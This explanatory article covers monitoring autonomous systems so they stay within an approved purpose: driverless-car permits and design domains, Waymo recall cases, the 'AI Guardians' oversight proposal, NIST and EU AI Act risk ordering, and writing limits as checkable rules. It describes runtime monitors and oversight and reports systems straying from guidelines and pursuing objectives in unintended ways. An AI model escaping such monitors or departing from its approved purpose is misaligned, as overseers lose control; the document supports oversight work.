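# Monitoring autonomous systems to keep their behaviour within a specified purpose

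## How an autonomous system departs from its purpose

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a driverless taxi or a software agent that writes code or books travel. Before the system goes into service, a regulator issues a permit or the company's own safety board approves its release for a particular use. Monitoring means checking that the system keeps to that use once it is running, and stepping in when it does not. Road vehicles are the best-documented examples because regulators publish the permits and many of the failures.

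### What a purpose consists of

The intended purpose of a system is the use that its provider specifies for it, including the context and conditions of that use. It has three parts: a task, the conditions in which the system may do it, and rules of conduct. The permit that California gave Mercedes-Benz in June 2023 for its Drive Pilot feature covers all three. The task is to drive on a highway while the human driver stays behind the wheel to take over when prompted. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023) limited the feature to designated highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour, and ruled out construction zones, flooded roads, and heavy rain or fog. The rules of conduct come from the California Vehicle Code, and a manufacturer has to verify that its technology can comply with the code when responding to situations on the road. The same software would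 be outside its purpose if it drove on a city street at night, even faultlessly, or if it broke the traffic code on a permitted highway at noon.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, within stated limits and without a human driver. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. The California DMV (2026) includes the ODD in its list of permits. For example, the delivery and robotaxi company Nuro may deploy its vehicles in two counties at any hour, at 25 to 35 miles per hour, in fair weather, light rain or moderate fog.

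An ODD is only useful if the system responds when it reaches the edge of it. Under safety guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must therefore be shown to drive safely inside its defined conditions, and must also detect when those conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state. Detection is one job of a runtime monitor, a component that checks a system against stated limits while it operates. The system reaches the safe state through its fallback, which is what it does when it can no longer continue its task within its limits. It may hand control to a human driver or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop. The standard definition of that condition, which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats, covers any trip that "cannot or should not be completed". The words "should not" matter because a car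 in perfect working order may still have left the conditions it was approved for.

### Four routes of departure

Drift is a change after approval that moves a system's conditions, behaviour or use away from what the approval covered. The system's surroundings may change, or its software, or how people use it. A system can also depart from its purpose without drift, if it pursues its objective in a way that its makers did not intend and nobody noticed beforehand.

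Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has described examples of most of these in its recall reports to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The reports are the company's own account of its failures and contain little information about how safe the cars are overall. Waymo maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do.

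On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down, and drove on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explained that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping. The recall covered systems dating back to March 2022, and Waymo did not blame a particular update; the road conditions had changed. The same day the company narrowed the approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and altered maps to keep its cars away from fast roads likely to flood.

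Because the surroundings can change, a monitor should continuously check whether current conditions still fall within the ODD. Detection alone is not enough, however. On the flooded road, the sensors detected the water, but the system did not respond by stopping.

In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to pass school buses that had their red lights flashing. The cars stopped, or started to stop, and then set off again before the lights went out. A check on the cars' surroundings would have found nothing odd about the buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the cause to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the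 software sometimes computed that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and moved the car on.

The useful check here is to compare each version of the system with the last. Engineers can run a new release through situations that the old one handled well, and after launch they can count problem events, which is how Waymo found the fault. Its field monitoring picked up a car passing a bus on 22 September, but nobody recognised that event as the first of a series until later. In October engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and identified the cause, and between 5 and 17 November the company sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles. By then the events had led to 12 citations but no collisions.

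A fix is also a software change and needs the same scrutiny. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this fix had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Each of these changes had a date, but a system that keeps learning in service can change without a release, so there is no new version number to prompt another test.

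People can also take a system outside its purpose while the software runs as designed. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead but relies on the driver to watch the road, and some drivers stop watching. Under *J3016* (2018), the standard vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering body SAE International, such a person "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it". The standard assigns roles according to the system's design, regardless of what the people in the car are doing.

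Tesla warned drivers using Autopilot to keep their hands on the wheel and stay alert, but Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) observed in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* that the public tended to expect systems built as limited "partners" to fully replace a person. Testing the software more thoroughly would not change that expectation, so the check has to be on the user. Under its California permit, Mercedes must make owners watch a video about what Drive Pilot can do before they activate it. That is a fairly weak check because it happens once, before the driver has had time to grow complacent. Monitoring the driver's attention during the trip would be a stronger one.

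The hardest departures to catch are those in which the system does what its objective rewards. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo had wanted the cars to avoid hazards, but not by driving at speed through roadworks. It is unclear how many of the seven cars went wrong in this way, because any car that failed to recognise the construction zone had a perception fault, and its priorities may have been sound.

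The school bus case also partly fits this category. A rule against obstructing buses led cars to drive past them, but the flaw appeared only after an unrelated update. A single incident can therefore have more than one cause, and investigators who stop at the first one they find may leave another in place.

Engineers who judge such behaviour by the system's own ranking of hazards will approve it, because the car did well by that ranking. They need a limit on the result, such as never entering a coned-off lane, that applies whatever the planning software has computed. Adjusting the ranking may not be enough. In June, Waymo adjusted it and improved how the cars recognise construction zones, then began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reported that at least eight similar incidents followed between 1 October and 6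 November. Three more cars entered closed lanes within days of a further update. California barred Waymo from its freeways that month, and the company halted freeway driving across the United States.

### The proposal for AI Guardians

Engineers had long used one program to watch another before Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) turned the practice into a general proposal. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, divided AI into operational systems, which do the work, and second-order oversight systems, called "AI Guardians". A guardian would check that an operational system had not strayed unduly from its programmers' guidelines, and would bring it back if it had. Etzioni and Etzioni compared this to workers having supervisors and businesses having accountants.

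The Etzionis gave three reasons why people could not monitor autonomous systems unaided. First, the systems learn, collecting data after launch and adjusting themselves to it faster than any person can follow. Second, they are opaque, sometimes because a company keeps its algorithm secret, because the public lacks the technical knowledge, or because machine learning or the sheer number of programmers means that even the program's makers cannot understand it. Third, they are autonomous, making numerous choices without human input, and may even act against the guidelines that programmers installed. The evidence for this last claim was thin. The Etzionis cited automatic emergency brakes that stop a car for no good reason, which looks more like mistaken detection than a machine departing from its instructions.

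Etzioni and Etzioni's main example was speeding. A car starts with an instruction to keep to the speed limit, finds that the cars around it exceed the limit, and adjusts its own driving to match. To prevent this, an "AI Monitor" in the car would check what it had learned against the law. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016), a companion article for lawyers, added that such a monitor would check the speed limit and the distance to other cars without fatigue, even with no passenger aboard. It also concluded that if a car's guidance system changes as it drives, testing and certifying the car once before release is not enough.

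The example is weak evidence that cars would learn to speed. The law article's footnote for it cites a BBC report that Google had designed its driverless cars to exceed the limit, so the speeding was an engineer's decision. In 2017 they added that the Tesla in a fatal crash the year before had been travelling nine miles per hour over the limit, but they did not show that the car had learned to do so. The speeding car is best read as a thought experiment. The conclusion about certification still holds, because it requires only that the system changes after approval. Waymo's August 2025 release changed an approved system without any learning on the road.

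The Etzionis wrote that operational systems need "a great degree of latitude" to act on what they learn, and that rigid controls would stifle their development. They used the word "unduly" because a learning system is meant to stray somewhat. They did not say how much straying is too much, and a monitor cannot work until somebody does. They also thought the guardian need not be cleverer than the system it oversees. A household circuit breaker, for example, is reliable even though it is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison works well for speed, since a monitor needs little more than the car's speed and the posted limit. It works less well for the closed freeway lanes, because a monitor would have to recognise a construction zone, which Waymo's driving software may have failed to do. Later architectures that let a simple component restrain a complex controller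 have faced the same difficulty.

Etzioni and Etzioni admitted that they had "no new answer" to the question of who guards the guardians. They argued that people should have the final say over both operational and oversight systems, and that every system should have an off-switch within easy reach. They saw nothing morally wrong in overriding a machine's choices or reprogramming a machine that harms people, because they regarded a smart car that strays as a malfunctioning tool. The off-switch would let a person stop using the car, but the monitoring program would apply for as long as the car was in use. They imagined a monitoring program that would let passengers override the driving software at will, but would steer the car to the roadside if the passengers began to drive dangerously.

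This answer is hard to reconcile with the proposal's premise that no person can follow the changes in a learning system, because a person holding an off-switch may then not know when to press it. The car that drove into the flood had no one inside who could have used a switch.

### The order of the work

Most of the work of monitoring goes into giving people that knowledge, or into building systems that can act without waiting for them. The team first decides which risk questions to ask, because no team can watch for everything. It then writes the purpose down as limits that a program or an inspector can check. It needs those limits before it can build detectors for conditions outside them and track rates across a whole fleet for changes too gradual to show up in one car. When the system reaches a limit, something has to restrain it or start the fallback. AI agents, which are language-model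 systems that plan and take actions with tools over many steps, need the same treatment, although their limits concern tasks and permissions rather than roads and weather. Some departures will still happen, and operators then have to report them to someone with the power to order a correction. If the owner wants the system to do something new, the old approval does not cover that use, and the team has to go back to the risk questions.

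## Deciding which risk questions come first

A company could list hundreds of things that might go wrong with an autonomous system, from a dirty sensor to an unfair decision, which is more than its staff could ever check. One common way to set priorities is to start with fitness for purpose, meaning whether the system does its specified task well enough, in its specified conditions, for people to use it. The company investigates doubts about fitness first and turns to other risks only after the system has passed.

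### Five questions, and what each answer leaves to monitor

The rule breaks down into five questions. Is the purpose acceptable? Does the system achieve it? Under what conditions does it do so? What happens outside those conditions? Who bears the consequences of its errors? The main frameworks address most of these questions, but they start with different ones.

If the answer to an early question is "no", the later questions don't need answering. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of researchers at Harrisburg University who announced a paper in 2020 claiming to infer criminality from a person's appearance "with no racial bias". Appearance has no plausible link to criminality, except through biased decisions about whom to treat as a criminal, so no such software could do its job. There is then no need to ask how it performs in poor light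 or whether its users run a good appeals procedure. Testing it for racial bias could do harm, since a good score would make a useless product look respectable.

A "yes" to a risk question needs monitoring, because it depends on facts that may change after launch. Suppose a city lets a company run small delivery robots on its pavements. If the city accepted the purpose because the robots carry only parcels, someone has to notice if the company starts using their cameras to record passers-by. If the city judged the robots worthwhile because they deliver on time, the company should track late deliveries. If the robots passed their tests in dry weather, the company needs to know when it rains, and if they are safe in rain only because they stop and wait, it needs to count how often they fail to stop. If most of the errors affect people in wheelchairs, the company needs to count those errors separately,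 because the risk to wheelchair users could rise while the average risk to pedestrians falls.

The questions overlap. Whether a purpose is acceptable depends partly on who bears the consequences of the system's errors, and a team may not know that until it has tested the system. Most teams will therefore go through the list more than once.

### Function before ethics

Raji and colleagues argued for asking early whether a system works. They said that debates about AI ethics tended to skip this question, and that people who worried about fairness, explanations or misuse often assumed the product did what its seller claimed.

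Raji and colleagues reviewed a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, compiled with journalists' help, to show how often that assumption fails. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and caused harm, and sorted the causes into four groups. The right-hand column below adds how monitoring after launch could help with each group.

| Group | Kinds of failure | What monitoring can add |
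|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data have no real link to the target, or nobody can obtain the data that the task needs | Very little, because the system should not be in service |
| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation, missing safety features | Late discovery of faults that testing should have found |
| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks, uses that the designers did not plan for | Early warning, which is its main job |
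| Communication failures | False or exaggerated claims, or sale for a use that the product cannot reliably serve | A comparison of measured performance with the seller's claims |

One example of an engineering failure is the formula Idaho built in 2011 to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some of them reported sudden, drastic cuts, the state refused to explain the calculation and called it a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it. The developers had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense, and had built the formula on the rest. The state had people to review appeals, but they said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's result, so their review could not catch its errors.

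In 2015, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to sit their English exam for a British visa. It labelled 58% of 58,459 tests "invalid" and another 39% "questionable". The Home Office, which runs immigration, could not validate the results itself and did not get an expert opinion at that stage, but it started cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests. Experts later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. If those rates applied to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,000 people would have been wrongly accused. The Home Office needed a figure for the acceptable error rate before it cancelled any visas, and a monitor would have needed the same figure.

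Raji and colleagues gave two practical reasons for putting function first. Function is usually easier to measure than fairness or legitimacy, and focusing on it makes the law simpler to apply. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. A company defending a hiring tool against a discrimination claim has to show that the tool predicts what it should before a court considers whether it is too discriminatory.

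They were less sure how to define function. They called the dictionary's "fitness for a product's intended use" helpful but incomplete, because some intended uses are impossible. Checking a product against the seller's own specification is also incomplete, because the seller may have specified too little to solve the buyer's problem. Anyone who uses fitness for purpose as a criterion therefore has to examine the purpose as well as the test results.

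The 283 cases show many ways systems can fail, but not how common failure is, because Raji and colleagues picked them from a collection of failures. In 2022 they also described fears of losing control of highly intelligent systems as "extremely premature". That remark has become outdated as systems have grown more capable, but their ordering of the risk questions doesn't depend on it, since a very capable model can still be unfit for a particular job.

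### NIST's decision to go ahead or stop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a similar order into its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means building a culture of risk management across the organisation. Mapping means establishing the context needed to understand an AI system's risks, which includes writing down its intended purposes, its users and where it will run. Measuring means using tests and other methods to analyse, assess, benchmark and monitor risk. Managing means regularly allocating resources to the risks that have been mapped and measured.

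An organisation can stop work on an AI system at two points. After mapping, it should know enough for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. It can make this decision before it spends much on testing. Later, it uses test results to determine "whether the AI system achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives" and whether to proceed. NIST's companion guidance, *Manage*, adds that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem and advises organisations to consider methods without AI.

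NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) also ranks the qualities that make a system trustworthy. It describes "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for safety, security, fairness and the other qualities. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability means that the system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Neither can be assessed until someone has stated the intended use and the conditions.

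The same document gives the most urgent priority to risks of death or serious injury. Validity still comes first, because it determines whether the system should be in service. The remaining risks are then ranked by severity.

Several of NIST's recommendations use the system's stated purpose to guide monitoring. The organisation should monitor how the system behaves in production, show that it can fail safely when it goes beyond the limits of its knowledge, and give named people the means to switch it off if its results are "inconsistent with intended use". But NIST sets no pass marks. Organisations choose their own tolerance for risk, so the strictness of the go/no-go decision depends on them. Once they have a governance structure, they may carry out the functions in any order. NIST is now revising the framework.

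The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) uses a flat list of nine risk categories, from financial risk to harm to people and the environment, with no question about purpose that a team must settle first. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplies the two, so an almost certain nuisance (5 × 1) gets the same score as a rare catastrophe (1 × 5). Whether the system works reliably is covered by just one of the categories, technical robustness. The team may weight some categories more heavily, and it may avoid a risk altogether by not going ahead. The method is useful for ranking the risks of a system that deserves to be in service, but it gives the team no clear point at which to ask whether the system should be in service at all.

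### Risk tiers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) bases a company's duties largely on what its system is for. The Act bans a few practices, such as scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires openness about others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. A system can be high-risk because it serves a listed use, such as screening job applicants, or because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that an outside body must assess.

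*Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, gives the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including its context and conditions, as the provider describes them in instructions, technical documents and advertising. It defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose.

Because advertising counts, a company cannot reduce its duties by writing narrow instructions and then selling the product for everything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the examples and marketing promote them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court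 of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

Providers also have to consider what the Act calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. One example is a driver who stops watching the road. Monitoring therefore extends beyond the use that the provider wants.

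Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025.

For cars, even the later date changes less than it seems to, because the AI Act leaves the detailed rules to the laws on type approval, the process in which a national authority certifies a new model before sale. For high-risk systems in type-approved vehicles, the directly applicable parts of the Act are essentially the article on classification, a new article on real-world testing, and a group of articles that mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. The European Union expects the vehicle laws to add matching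 requirements "in due course". Until they do, a carmaker that classifies its software as high-risk will find few duties in the Act itself.

### When the purpose itself is wrong

A system can be accurate, reliable and well documented while doing something it should not do. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for additional care. The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost in future, which Ragnedda and Ruiu describe as "competently predicting the wrong thing". The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Researchers found in 2019 that predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected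 for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5% of the total.

Ragnedda and Ruiu would have auditors examine a system's purpose before its performance. Auditors would ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not make public policy, but they argue that choosing what the system should predict was already a policy decision, and that an audit can at least identify who made it.

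A good test of function might also have caught the health algorithm if its owners had defined its purpose as finding the patients who most needed care. The algorithm would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs, but cost was a poor stand-in for need. Teams that put function first should therefore state the purpose as the result they want in the world, and treat the choice of what the software predicts as a guess at how to get it. That would still not help with a purpose that is wrong however it is worded, such as tracking political dissidents efficiently.

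A system has to pass on both legitimacy and function, so a company that properly assesses both will reach the same verdict in either order. The order does affect how much the company spends and what happens if it stops halfway. Function is often cheaper to test, which is a reason to start there when a product looks doubtful. But a company that has spent a year proving that its product works will find it hard to decide that the product should not exist.

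No measurement can settle whether a purpose is legitimate, and a company that judges its own purpose is likely to approve it. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have a say in the objective before deployment, but they do not say what should happen when those communities disagree.

### Effects that nobody intended

Another objection is that a system can harm people whatever its makers intended. AI Law Decoded's *"Intended Purpose" vs. "Effect" Under the EU AI Act*, a legal commentary, points out that the Act's rules often depend on more than a system's purpose. The ban on manipulative techniques covers systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, as long as significant harm results or is reasonably likely. In a hypothetical example from the commentary, a provider describes its hiring tool as mere decision support, but managers follow the tool's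 scores 94% of the time. That description would not protect the provider if an authority found that the tool was making the decisions in practice.

The EU wrote the same idea into a ban that applies from 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not put such a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce this material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The ban applies to people who use these systems only if they set out to make the material.

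Given this objection, a team needs to check more than whether people use the system as stated. Purpose is still a reasonable place to start, because a team can recognise unexpected effects only if it knows what to expect, and a clear purpose gives it that basis for comparison. For a hiring tool, AI Law Decoded recommends recording who makes the shortlist, what happens to them, how often recruiters overrule the tool, and what rejected candidates complain about. The company then compares these records with a baseline from before or shortly after launch. If recruiters almost never overrule the tool, they may simply be approving whatever it suggests.

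A monitor detects only the effects that someone thought to measure, and complaints reveal only those that people can recognise and trace to the system. A rejected applicant who never learns that software compiled the shortlist will not complain about it. NIST advises organisations to write down the risks they cannot or will not measure. This record does not make up for the missing measurements, but it shows the people in charge what they are not monitoring.

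### Models with no single purpose

The rule is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, which can write code, summarise medical notes and answer legal questions. Developers cannot list all the uses of such a model, so they cannot test its fitness for each one. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* when they tried to define what fairness requires of these models. A fairness rule for a hiring tool might require that each group's selection rate be at least 80% of any other group's, but a general-purpose model has no selection rates to compare until someone builds a hiring tool on it.

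Raman and colleagues suggest dividing the work. The company that provides the model should study how its design choices affect fairness later on, and disclose whom it supplies. The company that builds the model into a product knows the users and the setting, so it should test the product in that setting. On this view, a general-purpose model gets a purpose each time someone deploys it, and the five questions apply then.

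The deployer therefore needs to notice when it has chosen a purpose. CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft has forbidden the use of Copilot, its general assistant, for screening CVs, but a company's staff start using it for that. The company could take on the legal duties of a provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Its managers cannot monitor a use they do not know about, so they would first have to find out what staff do with the assistant.

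Legislators can also sort models by what they can do. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risk as specific to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A regulator can apply this test before anyone has decided what the model is for. Others have proposed restricting a trained model to the purposes stated for it, a form of purpose limitation.

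Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, however. A model above a computing threshold may be used only to draft emails, while Idaho's benefit formula, which cut people's care, would have fallen far below any such threshold. Sorting models by capability suits dangers that are present in every use of a model, such as an ability to help with cyberattacks. It is little help in judging whether a particular product is fit for its job.

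### One driver-assistance feature under four orderings

Suppose a carmaker wants to sell a highway driving feature that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The table shows where a team would start under each approach.

| Ordering | First question | What the team would monitor | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
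| Function-first | Does the feature drive safely with an ordinary person supervising it? | Lane departures, late braking, the driver's attention | Whether drivers should have to supervise a machine at all |
| Legitimacy-first | Who chose this division of labour, and who gets hurt when it fails? | Injuries to people outside the car, complaints and their outcomes | Faults in the cameras or brakes |
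| Use-tier | What does the carmaker say the feature is for? | Use that departs from the instructions, and advertising that goes beyond them | Poor performance within the stated use |
| Capability-based | How capable is the underlying model? | New abilities in later versions of the model | Almost everything about driving |

Under the function-first approach, the result depends on whether the team counts the driver as part of the system. A team that tests only the software could record excellent lane-keeping and approve the feature. Raji and colleagues would count the driver. They cite fatal crashes involving a Tesla and an Uber test car. US crash investigators blamed missing safeguards, such as a warning when the driver's hands leave the wheel, and considered their absence a more serious hazard than the software's failure to detect a truck or a pedestrian.

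Ragnedda and Ruiu designed their questions mainly for decisions in areas such as jobs, welfare and policing, but they also apply to driving. The buyer gets the comfort of the feature, while road workers and cyclists share the risk without having agreed to it. A team that starts with this imbalance might ask whether the carmaker could get most of the safety benefit from automatic emergency braking alone, which leaves the driver with something to do.

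The use-tier approach raises the legal question of which systems count as safety components. Emergency braking plainly does, because its purpose is to prevent injury. The carmaker might describe lane-keeping as a convenience, and since July 2026 the AI Act has excluded systems that serve only the non-safety aspects of assistance or convenience. But the European Union added that a system is a safety component, whatever its label, if its failure would endanger people, and a steering failure at highway speed certainly would. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement, such as supervision, has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. After classifying its systems, the carmaker would still find most of its duties in the vehicle laws.

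Someone who sorts by capability would probably ask nothing further about the driving feature, because software that only steers and brakes is not a general-purpose model. Sorting by capability becomes useful if several carmakers build their features on one large model, since one flaw could then appear in all of their cars at once.

For this feature, it makes sense to ask first whether drivers can stay alert while the car steers itself for an hour. If they cannot, the stated purpose is one of Raji and colleagues' impossible tasks, and better lane-keeping will not change that. If they can, the carmaker still has to keep checking, because the drivers in its tests were new to the feature and its customers will have years to get used to it.

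## Writing the purpose as limits that can be checked

Once a company has decided that a system should be in service, it has to turn the description of the system's purpose into limits that an inspector or a program can check. Two people who disagree about whether a car is "suited to city traffic" will still agree, from its speed record, about whether it exceeded 50 km/h.

### From one sentence to a table

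Suppose a company called Tern wants to run driverless taxis in the invented port city of Westhaven. It describes their purpose in one sentence: the taxis carry passengers around central Westhaven, without a driver, in ordinary weather, and obey the law. A regulator could not check much of this, because "central Westhaven" has no defined boundary and "ordinary weather" on that coast might include a November gale.

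Tern first defines the task of carrying passengers as taking one to four people on a booked trip between mapped stops, which rules out parcels. It then defines the ODD by listing the features of the surroundings that affect driving, such as road type, rain and visibility, and giving each one a range of permitted values. For the rules of conduct, it selects the parts of the traffic code that apply on those roads and adds a few rules of its own.

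Each limit also needs a quantity, a threshold and a source of measurement. "Light rain" becomes no more than 4 mm per hour, averaged over five minutes, at a sensor on the roof. Because of the averaging, a half-minute burst at 20 mm per hour in an otherwise dry five minutes counts as 2 mm per hour and stays within the limit. Tern chose 4 mm because that was the heaviest rain in which its cars had passed their braking tests, and it records this reason beside the number.

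| Part of the purpose | Limit | Source of measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One to four people on a booked trip between mapped stops | Booking record, seat sensors |
| Place | Inside a mapped boundary, on roads with a limit of 50 km/h or less | Satellite positioning, map |
| Time | 06:00 to 23:00 | Clock |
| Rain | At most 4 mm per hour, or 2 mm after dark, averaged over five minutes | Roof sensor |
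| Visibility | At least 200 m | City weather stations |
| Standing water | None across the full width of the lane | Cameras |
| Speed | Never above the legal limit | Wheel sensors, city register of speed limits |
| Closed lanes | No part of the car inside a coned-off lane | Cameras, city roadworks notices |
| Distance | At least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead | Radar |
| Occupants | Every seat belt fastened while the car moves | Buckle sensors |
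| Vehicle | All cameras and radars pass their self-test, and the map is less than a day old | Onboard diagnostics |

Some of these limits are stand-ins for what Tern cares about. The danger in a flood is deep water, but depth is hard to judge from camera images, so Tern forbids its taxis from driving through any water that covers the whole lane. As a result, the taxis will sometimes avoid a harmless puddle.

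### How the standards describe conditions

Tern can take its categories from existing standards. The SAE vocabulary, J3016, lists the kinds of restriction that an ODD may contain: environmental, geographical, time-of-day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ISO 34503 (2023) covers how to specify an ODD. OpenODD, from the standards association ASAM, adds a format that both people and software can read. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenODD as a hierarchy with three main branches: scenery (roads and infrastructure), environment (weather and lighting) and dynamic objects (which include vehicles and pedestrians). Each branch divides into finer attributes.

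A company using OpenODD also has to decide how to treat conditions it did not list. Anything unlisted is outside the ODD in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. Tern's table does not include trams, so a street with trams would be forbidden in restrictive mode and allowed in permissive mode. The company can choose a mode for the whole ODD or for single attributes. It might be restrictive about road types and permissive about the make and colour of other cars, which would be impractical to list.

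Restrictive mode is safer for a regulator reading the permit, but a taxi can only stay away from trams if Tern has given it a way to recognise them. A company that forgot to list trams probably hasn't built a tram detector either.

One way to find such gaps is to test the list of conditions against scenarios. Felske and colleagues work on farm machinery, which drives in order to do another job, and a harvester's speed depends on the crop as well as the ground. They therefore add the work process to a description originally made for roads, then repeatedly check the list against scenarios drawn from that description. Tern could do the same with a scenario in which a passenger books a trip to a street market on a Saturday morning. Its table has no limit on crowds, so nobody could tell from it whether the taxi should go.

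Felske and colleagues also describe a NATO standard for military vehicles that lets planners mark terrain data as measured, inferred or notional. Tern's roof sensor measures the rain falling on the car, but visibility on the next street is inferred from a weather station that may be two kilometres away. An inspector would want to know this before relying on the visibility estimate.

China's national standard GB/T 45312-2025, which is recommended but not compulsory, widens the list to include the people in the vehicle and the vehicle itself, and calls the result "operational design conditions". *自动驾驶汽车的设计运行条件具体指什么？* (车圈寻访社, 2026), from a motoring column on the Chinese portal Sina, gives examples of each kind of condition. If a person shares the driving, the system has to monitor that person's attention, posture and seat belt. It also has to check its own speed, sensors and maps. The conditions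 outside the car are finely graded, with one class of visibility running from 200 to 500 metres and separate entries for potholes, ruts and gravel.

According to the column, the manufacturer must declare every item on the standard's list either "allowed" or "not allowed". The system has to keep recognising an allowed condition and carry on driving. If a condition is not allowed, the system must refuse to start or safely leave the driving task. The manufacturer therefore has to state whether gravel is allowed, although it may still overlook something that the standard leaves out.

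The last two rows of Tern's table follow the Chinese approach. Without them, a taxi with a mud-covered camera would be inside its limits on any dry road in central Westhaven.

### Turning a rule into a number

Rules of conduct are harder to write than conditions because they concern what a car does over time. Signal temporal logic is a notation for such rules that lets a program calculate whether a car kept a rule and by how much.

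For "never exceed the speed limit", the program subtracts the car's speed from the limit at each moment and takes the smallest result:

margin = minimum over time of (limit − speed)

Suppose a taxi in a 50 km/h zone records speeds of 47, 49 and 52 km/h. Subtracting each speed from the limit gives margins of 3, 1 and −2 km/h. The smallest margin is −2 km/h, so the taxi broke the limit by 2 km/h. If the smallest margin were positive, the taxi would have kept to the limit in every reading.

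Engineers can build longer rules from a few words, each of which has its own calculation.

| Word in the rule | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Always | Take the smallest margin over the period |
| At some point | Take the largest margin over the period |
| A and B | Take the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | Take the larger of the two margins |
| Not A | Reverse the sign of A's margin |
| If A, then B | Treat it as "not A, or B" |

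Tern might require that whenever a passenger presses the stop button, the taxi slows to 1 km/h or less at some point in the next 30 seconds. After one press, the taxi's speed is 40 km/h at ten seconds, 15 at twenty and 0 at thirty. Subtracting each speed from the 1 km/h limit gives −39, −14 and +1. The taxi only has to meet the limit at some point, so the margin is the largest of these, +1, and the taxi kept the rule. After another press, the speeds are 40, 30 and 12, and the margin is −11. The rule applies to every press, so the margin for the day is the smaller of the two, −11.

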